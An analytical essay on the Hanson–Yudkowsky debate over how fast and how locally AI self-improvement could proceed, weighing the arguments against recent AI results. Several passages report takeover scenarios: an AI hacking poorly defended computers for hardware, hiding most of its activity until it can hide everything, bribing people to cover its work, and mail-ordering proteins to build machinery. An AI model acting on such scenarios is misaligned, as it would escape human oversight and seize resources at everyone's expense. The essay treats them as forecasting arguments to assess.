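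In the post he called the chimpanzee evidence "only a light suggestion". The human and chimpanzee lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the difference could be the sum of many changes. He also pointed out that evolution can't build a brain that is complete except for one essential part, because every ancestor had to work without that part. Someone would have to explain what the final changes were. One candidate was the brain's ability to model or control itself. Another was motivation, such as greater curiosity. In that case he would not expect a jump in AI, only an AI that was more effective at early stages than human evolution would suggest. He allowed that the comparison might not apply to minds that programmers build.

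By 2013 Yudkowsky was relying more heavily on the comparison with evolution. He imagined engineers taking 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He said this would astonish him, since natural selection had needed hundreds of millions of years for the first stage and only about two million for the second. He described human intelligence as icing on a chimpanzee cake, a small addition that anyone able to build the rest should manage.

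Yudkowsky used an argument from Hanson about lockpickers to answer a possible objection that the last step, from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans, was a fluke that looks easy only because nobody exists to wonder about it on planets where it failed. In the argument, a great many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who open all five will, on average, have spent about equally long on each, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. If evolution got through several very improbable steps, they should likewise be spread roughly evenly over the history of life. The last step took too little time to be one of them.

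### The village idiot and Einstein

In lectures on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky often drew a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which he thought was how most people pictured intelligence. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts this with the line he preferred, which has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and continues a long way to the right. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this second diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

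Yudkowsky compared intelligences by how much their brain designs differed. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences in how well they run. In the 2008 chapter, the whole range between them is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. He used the scale to ask why an AI that had come all the way from amoeba to village idiot would stop at human genius. He also inferred from it that steady progress might look like a sudden jump, because people tend to regard anything less intelligent than a dull human as "dumb" and might not notice how far an AI had come until it passed everybody. He did not find that exact scenario plausible, because he didn't expect the progress to be steady.

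This is a good argument against treating Einstein as a natural limit, but it gives no reason to expect anything special at the human level. If the human range is a dot on the scale, an AI could pass through it as uneventfully as it passed the level of a mouse. The chimpanzee comparison also undermines the scale somewhat. If a modest change in brain design can separate people, who build rockets, from apes, who don't, Einstein's brain could be very like an ordinary one and still be far better at physics. Hofstadter was right if the scale measures what people can do in physics.

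### Smart enough to do AI theory

The stronger reason for placing the jump near human level concerns the AI's ability to improve itself. An AI that can edit its own code may still depend on its programmers for every idea about how minds work. Yudkowsky wrote in "Hard Takeoff" that to take over all of this work from them, the AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He expected a discontinuity at that point and said the "real FOOM" would occur then.

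He placed this point near human level because he thought the ability to do AI theory would appear at about the same time as an architecture that could handle whatever humans can. He admitted that he did not trust this intuition but had nothing better to go on.

In his post of the next day, Yudkowsky argued that a narrow program, good at AI research and little else, was unlikely to arrive first. He thought each human ability was the final product of many specialized parts of the brain passing work to one another, so getting humanlike performance in only one field would be like having a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Deep Blue could win at chess by inhuman means, but he doubted that anything could do humanlike research in biology without a whole mind that could learn many other jobs too.

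Yudkowsky later weakened this claim in a footnote. He wrote that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might have outsized programming ability, just as chess programs are very good at chess, and he didn't rule out that it could improve itself to the human level. This is a large concession because it makes skill at improving AI the threshold, and general human ability only one way of reaching it.

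Hanson had doubted from the start that there was one level to reach. On 30 November 2008, in one line of a short list of doubts, he asked whether a single number for "smarts" could summarize most of what a variety of AIs can do.

### Culture and natural selection

The moon landing is poor evidence about individual brains, because no one could have done it alone. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, an AI with a better brain than ours would probably not make a second gain of the same size.

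Yudkowsky set out this objection at length himself, and replied that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even with a million years and a device for transferring skills directly between their brains. He also thought humans might be only 1% of the way across the threshold of communication, because people have to explain things to each other in words, while AIs could copy whole skills.

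He conceded that the first 1% might be worth more than all the rest. In his example, a thousand beings who can share a little of their thinking outdo a hundred million who can't share any, but a thousand who share perfectly may still lose to a hundred million who share a little. But he also pointed to the printing press, which came much later than speech and writing yet seemed to bring larger gains. He was willing to believe that human ancestors had crossed some thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that none were left.

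That seems reasonable, but it only supports the idea that minds can go far beyond ours, without showing where the next threshold is. Another difficulty is that developers train language models on much of what people have written, so these systems start with a large part of what human ancestors had to build up through culture. AI may therefore already have made much of the jump that culture makes possible.

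Another objection is that evolution didn't select humans for scientific ability. Yudkowsky also used this fact. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he wrote that humans are adapted to hunt deer and then argue cleverly for a larger share of the meat, and he compared Einstein's doing physics with such a brain to building a very fast car out of Jello. He concluded that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does, has used the same fact against the "last gear" argument. He argues that chimpanzees are useless at science because nothing selected their ancestors for it, and that an ability can appear abruptly when it is a side effect. AI developers, however, constantly look for useful abilities and will develop a weak version as soon as it is worth having.

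The objection is persuasive for any ability that developers can measure while it is still weak. It is less persuasive if an ability is worthless until several parts are in place, since developers would then have nothing to select for.

### Models that prove theorems and miscount mugs

Current systems provide a direct test of whether "human level" is a single level of ability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to check whether a model that solved one version could also solve the others, and do so repeatedly.

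The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a group, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses.

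Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries, and they favored questions where a failure would look absurd, so these scores don't measure how often models fail at easy things in general. But the failures are real, and they coexist with abilities almost no human has. The same researchers mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check.

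So AI did not reach human level at any single moment, and Hanson's one-line doubt was a good one. Abilities also arrived in a different order from the one the chimpanzee comparison implied. Yudkowsky expected engineers to have object recognition, which was part of the cake, before they got to the icing. Instead, developers got much of the icing, including language and mathematics, while machine vision was still unreliable. He had said that if his forecast about *Homo erectus* failed, he would conclude that engineers must have found a way to get similar performance without building anything like the real creature. Something of the kind seems to have happened, although there was never a recognizable *Homo erectus* stage.

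The toaster argument was more accurate. The same leading model can write programs, discuss biology and draft a contract, unlike a narrow specialist with common sense in only one field. Yudkowsky expected roughly this breadth from anything able to do research. He was wrong to expect it to come with human competence at everything people find easy.

The threshold is still plausible only if it is defined by AI research. A system would then cross it by being able to do all the work of improving AI, whether or not it could count mugs. Yudkowsky had already hinted at this definition in his footnote. But AI research is a mixture of tasks, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind and 25% of another, so a lab will probably cross this threshold one task at a time. Even an AI that understood the theory couldn't redesign itself at once, because it would still have to train a successor.

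Even if AI passed human level gradually, progress could accelerate sharply near the end. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's bottleneck, cutting the share of the work that people must do from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few. In practice, the need for experiments and chips would limit the gain well before that.

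Reliability has a similar effect. Suppose a research job takes 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time will finish about 90%. The jump would be smaller for an agent that can catch its own mistakes, but on long jobs a small improvement in a system that already looks nearly perfect can remove the need for supervision. This is the closest thing in current AI to a final small improvement with a large effect. The point at which it happens depends on how long the job is and how much harm a mistake does, and human level has no special role.

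## Why days or hours and not decades

An AI that could do all the work of improving itself might still take decades to get far beyond people. Feedback determines whether each gain comes sooner than the last, but not how long the first one takes. To argue for a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky also needed reasons to expect a fast start. He gave most of them in "Hard Takeoff", the post that compares humans with chimpanzees.

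### Fast chips and spare computers

A processor of 2008 carried out about two billion sequential steps a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second at most. A rule of thumb in neuroscience therefore holds that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Yudkowsky suspected that the brain runs so many neurons at once mainly to make up for their slowness. A well-designed mind on a midsize cluster of computers might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. Nobody knew how to write such a program, so this speed was going unused, and the first program that could use it would gain the benefit all at once.

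*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* repeats Yudkowsky's best illustration, which he aimed at the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Engineers used to double the density of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. Suppose they thought a million times faster. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in less than 21 hours. It would be odd if the next doubling still took a year and a half, but 47 seconds, a millionth of that time, is not believable either, because chip factories would not speed up along with the engineers. The example makes a good case that progress would get faster, though how much faster depends on the parts of the work that don't involve thinking.

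Yudkowsky's next reason was hardware overhang. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. It then studies the code of operating systems and routers, finds flaws, and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. He thought this might not require genius, only fairly simple reasoning about millions of bytes of code. The AI might also get the hardware legally, by finding a service in almost unlimited demand, renting a huge amount of computing power, and using only half of it to pay the bills.

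The brains of human ancestors grew fivefold over about five million years, while an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He compared the extra hardware to extra uranium, which can push a nuclear pile like Fermi's over the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

He did not think more hardware could make up for a bad program, and said he would not fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon. For a program somewhere between Deep Blue and a human in sophistication, he guessed that ten thousand times the hardware might bring only a tenfold increase in speed. That would cut the fifty years to five years, not days. The rest of the speedup would have to come from later improvements, each worth more because it would run on ten thousand times as many machines. The overhang therefore makes a hard takeoff more likely mainly by strengthening the feedback, and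 the case for one still depends on the argument that the feedback is strong.

Yudkowsky also thought people waste most of their thinking. He guessed that an AI could do science at least a thousand times faster just by avoiding false leads, attachment to silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

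### A week in processor steps

On 9 December 2008 Yudkowsky tried to show that a takeoff within a week was not as strange a prediction as it sounded. He gave the example of a man who told a reporter that his chance of winning the lottery was fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Telling the man that he won't win sounds like a bold forecast, but it only corrects his mistake of treating one combination of numbers as half of all the possibilities. Yudkowsky called this kind of forecast an "antiprediction". He argued that people make the same mistake about time by giving too much weight to the range between a week and a century, because their own lives happen there.

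He therefore counted in processor steps. The last column of this table converts his rounded figures into the time a brain would need to perform that many steps in sequence at a hundred per second.

| Length of takeoff | Steps in sequence at 2 GHz | Time at 100 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 10¹⁵ | About 320,000 years |
| Two years | 10¹⁷ | About 32 million years |
| A century | 10¹⁹ | About 3 billion years |

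Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff should last less than a week or more than a century. A century is only about 5,200 times as long as a week (ten thousand times by his rounded figures), and if nobody knows how many steps a takeoff needs, the number is unlikely to fall within so narrow a range. An AI that needed more than a century wouldn't matter, because a faster one would overtake it.

He admitted that this was a "pretty naive version of the timescale story", and it has a serious flaw. Besides the processor steps, he used a scale running from the Planck time, which is far shorter than anything physicists can measure, to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 factors of ten, and the range from a week to a century takes up fewer than four of them. But 43 of the 61 lie below one second, so anyone who spread their expectations evenly over the scale would have to give a 70% chance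 to a takeoff lasting less than a second, which nobody believes.

The choice of time unit matters too. Processor steps are the natural unit if an AI improves itself only by thinking and rewriting its code. If each improvement requires a month-long experiment, timescales shorter than a month no longer apply, and a takeoff of a few years no longer looks like an unlikely coincidence. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

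### Two years instead of a week

On 11 December Yudkowsky conceded that a two-year takeoff would still be dangerous enough for his argument, though he did not say that he now expected one. Two years is in the middle of the range that he had called an unlikely target two days earlier.

The concession makes the forecast easier to defend, because most of the doubts about its speed concern days and weeks. But the argument had depended on the short timescale. In Hanson's summary of the scenario, the AI goes from unnoticed to unstoppable with no moment when it is visible but still weak enough for others to "just nuke it". A takeoff within a week makes such a moment unlikely even if nobody tries to hide the AI. If the takeoff lasts two years, someone has to keep the AI hidden, which is why Hanson's reply was about the time the world would have to destroy it.

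Yudkowsky answered that projects had kept secrets for two years before. Earlier that month, he had also argued that an AI with social skills somewhat better than a person's could invent excuses or pay bribes to cover almost anything it wanted to do. Both replies are reasonable, but neither concerns processor speed. They also assume that the AI needs little from outside that people would notice, such as a new data center.

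### Hanson's doubling times

Hanson also expected very rapid change. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 shortly before the debate, he divided the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time for population or output to double | Speedup over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Not given |
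| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

If the next era brought a similar speedup, he wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to month. He thought the cause would probably be machines, such as emulated brains, that could do most mental work as well as people. The machines would not have to get any smarter for this to happen, because factories can turn out machine workers much faster than parents can raise children. The cost of computing also falls faster than the economy grows, and a larger computer industry would make it fall faster still.

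He expected some warning. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from the trend, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. A change like the shift to farming would be more sudden.

Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months, somewhat longer than his forecast of a week to a month. The forecast is closer to an earlier result from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In the May 2000 revision, he preferred a curve in which the economy was still moving slowly from farming to industry and would eventually double every 6.3 years. Applying past speedups in growth to 6.3 years gave a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which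 he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision came from the choice of curve. A simpler curve fitted nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gave possible doubling times from about 18 days to four years. The preferred curve also implied that growth would speed up, with the world economy doubling about every 13 years in 2020, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* puts the actual figure at about 25 years. This counts against the curve behind the most precise estimates, though it doesn't refute the idea of separate eras.

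Hanson's forecast is closer to Yudkowsky's than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson had estimated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to double its capability sixty times, which would take 14 months at one doubling a week and five years at one a month. A two-year takeoff would need a doubling every 12 days, which is within the range Hanson expected for the whole economy. Once Yudkowsky allowed two years, they disagreed more about whether the growth would happen in one machine or across the economy than about its eventual speed.

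### Why each distrusted the other's method

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extending a curve past the point where its cause would change. All the growth in Hanson's data came from people, whose brains ran at a constant speed. Yudkowsky had once used the steady improvement of chips to estimate when computers would match the brain, but gave this up because the answer depended on how well somebody wrote the program.

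He sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before launch because they understand each part precisely. For an ordinary project, such as writing a textbook, it is better to look at how long similar projects took, since people are too optimistic about their own plans. For something new, he thought the best anyone could do was reason loosely about causes and accept only conclusions that the arguments strongly favored, a method he called the "weak inside view". With it he could say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should be cut in half.

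Hanson objected that anybody can invent an abstraction that gives a dramatic answer about the distant future, where nobody can check it. If someone proposes a new kind of matter to explain the great empty regions of space, it makes sense to look for that matter nearby. Similarly, he wanted Yudkowsky to show first that "optimization power" and "recursion" could explain familiar cases of growth better than the concepts economists had tested for decades. In a 2013 post he added that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. One more new factor, even an important one, was therefore unlikely to cause another such speedup.

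Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans later did. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to find such abstractions. He also estimated a 25% to 50% chance that his own series would not continue.

Both criticisms were mostly right. By Yudkowsky's own account, the weak inside view can't distinguish hours from years, so his claim of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" went beyond what his method could support. Hanson's method does produce numbers, but the speedups in his article come from only two transitions, and the workers were human before and after both.

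### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Paul Christiano took up the case for a slower takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. His test for a slow takeoff, which doesn't require a definition of intelligence, is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times as fast as today, so a slow takeoff by this definition would still be the fastest growth in history. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was likely because a slightly worse version of anything useful usually comes first. Before an AI that is great at improving itself, there should be one that is mediocre at it, which should already be speeding up research.

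Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no period of rapid growth first. He agreed that weaker systems would precede the dangerous one, but thought they need not change the world much. The nearly critical uranium pile that existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one, he argued, produced no useful power. He argued that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked, and that companies could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. He also expected an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing to behave itself until it could hide everything.

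These arguments concern what people would notice, so they apply even if the technology improves smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress has not changed. Yudkowsky also believed that the technology itself would jump, as he thought intelligence had between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano argued against a fast takeoff but still gave it about one chance in three.

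Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about recent history. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, showed that adding a few new ideas to existing technology could break a trend. In a published follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said he still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world, but eventually found one about mathematics. Christiano described the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano said that if the AI won, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He warned that the result would be weak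 evidence about whether progress is smooth, because nobody had put much money into such systems and there was hardly any trend to break.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level in July 2025. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose reasoning model, under the same time limits as students and without tools or the internet. Yudkowsky had made the better forecast, although neither he nor Christiano had thought the result likely. But an AI had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, so a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano would have predicted. The result supports the view that AI was improving faster than Christiano expected more than it supports the view that AI improves in jumps.

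### What sets the pace now

Yudkowsky still argues from the speed of chips. He made the argument again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They assumed that a machine would need a thousand transistor operations to match one firing of a neuron, and still concluded that it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that rate, it would do about 190 years of human thinking in a week. They gave no timetable, and treated the outcome as much easier to predict than when or how it would happen.

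Current systems are faster than people by a much smaller factor. A large language model typically writes between tens and a few hundred words a second, while a person speaks two or three. The model produces words, or pieces of words, one at a time, and each has to pass through many layers of the network in order. Most of the computing power comes from huge numbers of parallel operations, so today's AI resembles the brain more than the fast, mostly sequential thinker that Yudkowsky imagined. He was right that machines would think faster than people, but the ratio of two billion to a hundred was a poor guide to how much faster.

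The overhang has also changed since 2008, when AI researchers used a tiny part of the world's computers. Now the leading labs buy most of the suitable chips they can get and keep them busy. When OpenAI restricted work on one model in August 2026, other projects quickly took most of the freed capacity. Ordinary computers on the internet would be of limited use to a large model, which needs chips with lots of fast memory and fast connections between them. A different kind of overhang remains, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A lab that finishes training a very capable AI can therefore run a great many copies at once on the same chips. That could multiply its research staff overnight, although the copies would have to share the chips with their own experiments.

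The clearest obstacle to a takeoff within days is the length of a training run. Developers usually need weeks or months to train a major new model, and more time for experiments beforehand. Even if each AI made the next one quicker to train, Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

If a full cycle of building a new model takes three months, a week is too short for even one cycle, while two years allows eight. Yudkowsky had guessed that an AI would improve by a factor of a hundred to a million between its critical point and molecular nanotechnology. Over eight cycles, each model would have to be between about 1.8 and 5.6 times as capable as the one before. Hanson's figure of sixty doublings would require a factor of about 180 each time. These numbers are only illustrative, because it isn't clear what a factor of two in capability means. But a two-year takeoff is compatible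 with the way labs now build AI, while a one-week takeoff would need large gains that don't depend on training a new model. An AI can improve its tools and instructions within a week, but nobody has shown that such changes alone can make a system much more capable.

In narrower fields, AI has passed through the whole human range in days. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it defeated that version by 100 games to none. This is the timescale Yudkowsky had in mind. But the computer could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it, and could determine the winner immediately from the rules. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go, not at designing learning programs, and people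 had spent years developing its methods. Similar speed is most plausible for skills that a computer can practice and check by itself, including some kinds of mathematics and programming.

General-purpose models can also go from failure to success quickly, though over months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

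Eight months is very short compared with the decades many people expected AI to need to reach human abilities. It is also long enough for companies to release several new models, so the test does not show one system improving itself. The change may be smaller than the scores suggest, because a modest improvement can turn failure into success on many games at once. The same model also gained almost thirty points from a different setup, so part of its success depended on the software around it, which developers can change much faster than they can train a model.

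## Why one system was expected to outrun everyone else

Even a very fast takeoff wouldn't necessarily put one system far ahead of the rest, since every laboratory could improve at the same rate. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to think the gains would be concentrated in one system. Hanson disputed that claim more than any other, and in November 2008 he opened the debate on it with a story that doesn't mention AI.

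### UberTool and Engelbart

Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes the chain leads back to the first one. When the loop is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most of these storms end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His imaginary company, UberTool, thinks it has found the tools for another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, use everything else in house, and come into the open only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries.

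Yudkowsky answered that such a company would need an invention on the scale of brains or industry. He would also distrust founders who talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan wouldn't act that way.

The next day Hanson offered a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart, who had published his plan for tools that improve tools in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people understood so early what computers could do. Yet his tools did not make his own team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart had lacked only a few insights, or that seeing modern software would have made much difference. Good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from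 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice, and he used hypothetical numbers to show how small Engelbart's gains could have been. Engelbart might have expected better writing tools to make people 20% more productive. If he overestimated tenfold the share of writing work spent struggling with the typewriter, the real gain was 2%. His team also got nearly all its progress from other people's chips and software. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, improving its own work by 50% speeds up its total progress by only half a percent.

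Yudkowsky concluded that for a takeoff to stay in one place, the system has to "swallow" as much as possible of the work that drives its progress. So he and Hanson agreed that Engelbart failed partly because he depended on everyone else. Hanson expected any future team to have the same problem, while Yudkowsky thought an AI could avoid it by doing the outsiders' thinking itself. One failed project can't settle this disagreement, and Engelbart is an imperfect test of UberTool because he showed his inventions to the world instead of hiding them.

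### What lets one competitor pull ahead

On 16 November Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms will beat the others. The gap widens if the firms start with unequal resources, if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy" design. It narrows if the firms buy from each other, own shares in each other, follow common standards, or find out what their rivals are doing.

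Hanson gave the most weight to information leaks. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but the first farmers and industrialists left far more room for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily than before, partly because people shared more standards, and he thought this was a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. He argued that competitors will differ more in performance if they differ more in design, and if each one's output quickly becomes its own input. He thought this self-reinforcement explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists, because their values differ and they are racing for a "Holy Grail". Hanson did not see why AIs should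 build on their own successes any more than human teams with tools do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to leaks in the 2011 debate. Hanson imagined two teams that each have thirty insights the other lacks. The insights keep leaking in both directions, so neither team's overall advantage gets very large. Yudkowsky said that anyone willing to spend a bit more money could keep secrets. When Hanson asked why firms don't do this, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency does.

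Yudkowsky also said that the history of technology is full of teams that got "way, way, way ahead" of others. Hanson replied that those teams got ahead at relatively narrow things, whereas the machine in the basement was supposed to get ahead at everything. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was narrow in this sense, a machine with a function, like a car. Hanson compared intelligence to a city, which is good because of thousands of details.

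One example supported Hanson. Carl Shulman had suggested that a company whose emulated workers ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market for them. But Yudkowsky himself brought up a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". This is a large concession because an AI project would have to win in the same inefficient world.

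The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib when the debate came out as a book, sided with Hanson. He expected superintelligence, if it ever came, to arrive gradually and in many places at once, because clever people don't seem to make themselves cleverer and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. But these are reasons to doubt self-improvement itself, and they would apply equally to a takeoff in which all systems advanced together.

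### The rest of the supply chain

Yudkowsky used batteries to explain what he meant by swallowing. Demonstrating a battery 50% better than its rivals produces only a news story until a factory can make it, and most such stories come to nothing. If machines could instantly rebuild anything from atoms, the same demonstration might cause a military crisis. The danger grows when an improvement also speeds up the researchers. He imagined emulated scientists running ten thousand times as fast as people, so a fifty-minute lead over other countries would amount to almost a year of work. His general rule was that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable". He didn't expect this particular future, and he acknowledged that rivals who traded enough of their discoveries might stay level.

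Hanson answered with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", arguing that futurists habitually imagine too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that need nothing from Earth, although self-sufficient towns in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build one. People who expect a local takeoff must similarly assume that progress in one area of technology depends only on advances that a small group can keep producing at will, and that this one area is enough to take over the world. Small isolated groups were becoming more capable, he wrote, but so were small groups that traded, and those were still far more capable.

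By Yudkowsky's standard, no AI company has yet absorbed its supply chain, since the leading ones depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. The search for better algorithms is the part of their work that depends least on outsiders, and AI agents are taking it over faster than any other part. A company could therefore become self-sufficient in research well before it does in anything else.

### Minds with nothing to trade

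Yudkowsky made the main argument for locality in his post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" on 3 December. At that time nobody could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. A programmer could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but the program had to learn from it on its own. Yudkowsky expected this to last. He argued that even if two AIs had identical code, once each had formed its own concept of an apple from seeing one for the first time, their thoughts about apples would be "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would have even less in common, and he found it hard to imagine any two of the designs he had seen at conferences exchanging knowledge.

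Improvements to the code would be no easier to trade. An AI could change its own program much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built on a different program, so each AI would keep its own gains and use them to make further ones.

Sufficiently sophisticated AIs might understand each other's designs well enough to trade improvements, but Yudkowsky expected this to happen too late to stop one from pulling ahead. An AI that could see what another's improvement was for and rebuild it in its own terms could already do AI theory, and he expected the intelligence explosion to start at about that level.

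Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared everything with each other, they could not share it with people, because nobody can upgrade human brains. Humanity would be like a country that "no one can invest in" and that can't adopt new technology. Growth could then be "local" to AIs as a group rather than to one project. A thousand AI projects could rise together, with no single winner, and still leave every human being behind. Yudkowsky forecast that one machine would beat the others, but his fear did not really require it.

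Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology begins in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later looks obvious. People once had steam-powered cars and sent letters through pneumatic tubes. He thought the designs at AI conferences were incompatible because visionaries work that way, while companies with customers try much harder to match standards. He imagined a large community of such companies, with similar designs and shared content, whose products improved mostly by accumulating more content. The whole industry might grow very fast, but he found it hard to picture one project "zooming vastly ahead of others". A project would need a long run of powerful design insights to do that. Even twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would multiply its ability only a millionfold, which he considered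 "nowhere near enough".

### From cleverer to in charge

An AI could be far ahead of every rival and still have no power over anyone. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the step from a lead to power in the comments on Hanson's post about manufacturing. In the post, Hanson disputed the idea that advanced factories will naturally become small and self-contained. He argued that big plants are often cheaper, local ones are more flexible, and nobody could say how the balance would shift. He concluded that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build what it needs without anyone noticing.

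Yudkowsky thought that a mail order for a few proteins might be enough to get an AI started, since biology already runs on tiny machinery that copies itself. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed. A "week-old box", with no visible effect on the world except some mail, would know how to build a small industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world". In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky did not answer this objection and instead discussed how much computing power a mind needs.

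In their exchange, they treat a series of steps as one leap. The AI has to learn enough about the physical world, turn that knowledge into working equipment, build more of it than everyone else can resist, and finish before anyone reacts. Yudkowsky had been more careful a few days earlier. He wrote that a group whose machines could copy themselves a week before anyone else's would not thereby rule the world, because it would still have to design whatever it needed to govern. He thought designing and debugging were the hard part even when manufacturing was free. A much better mind would presumably design faster, but how much faster depends on how often it has to test its designs.

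Hanson, by contrast, may have overestimated how capable an AI would have to be to take over the world. He measured capability by something like economic output and reasoned that, with about ten billion people in the world, the AI would have to be about ten billion times as capable as one person. That would follow if it had to outproduce everyone combined. But governments and companies routinely control people whose combined output is far larger than their own, because those people don't act together.

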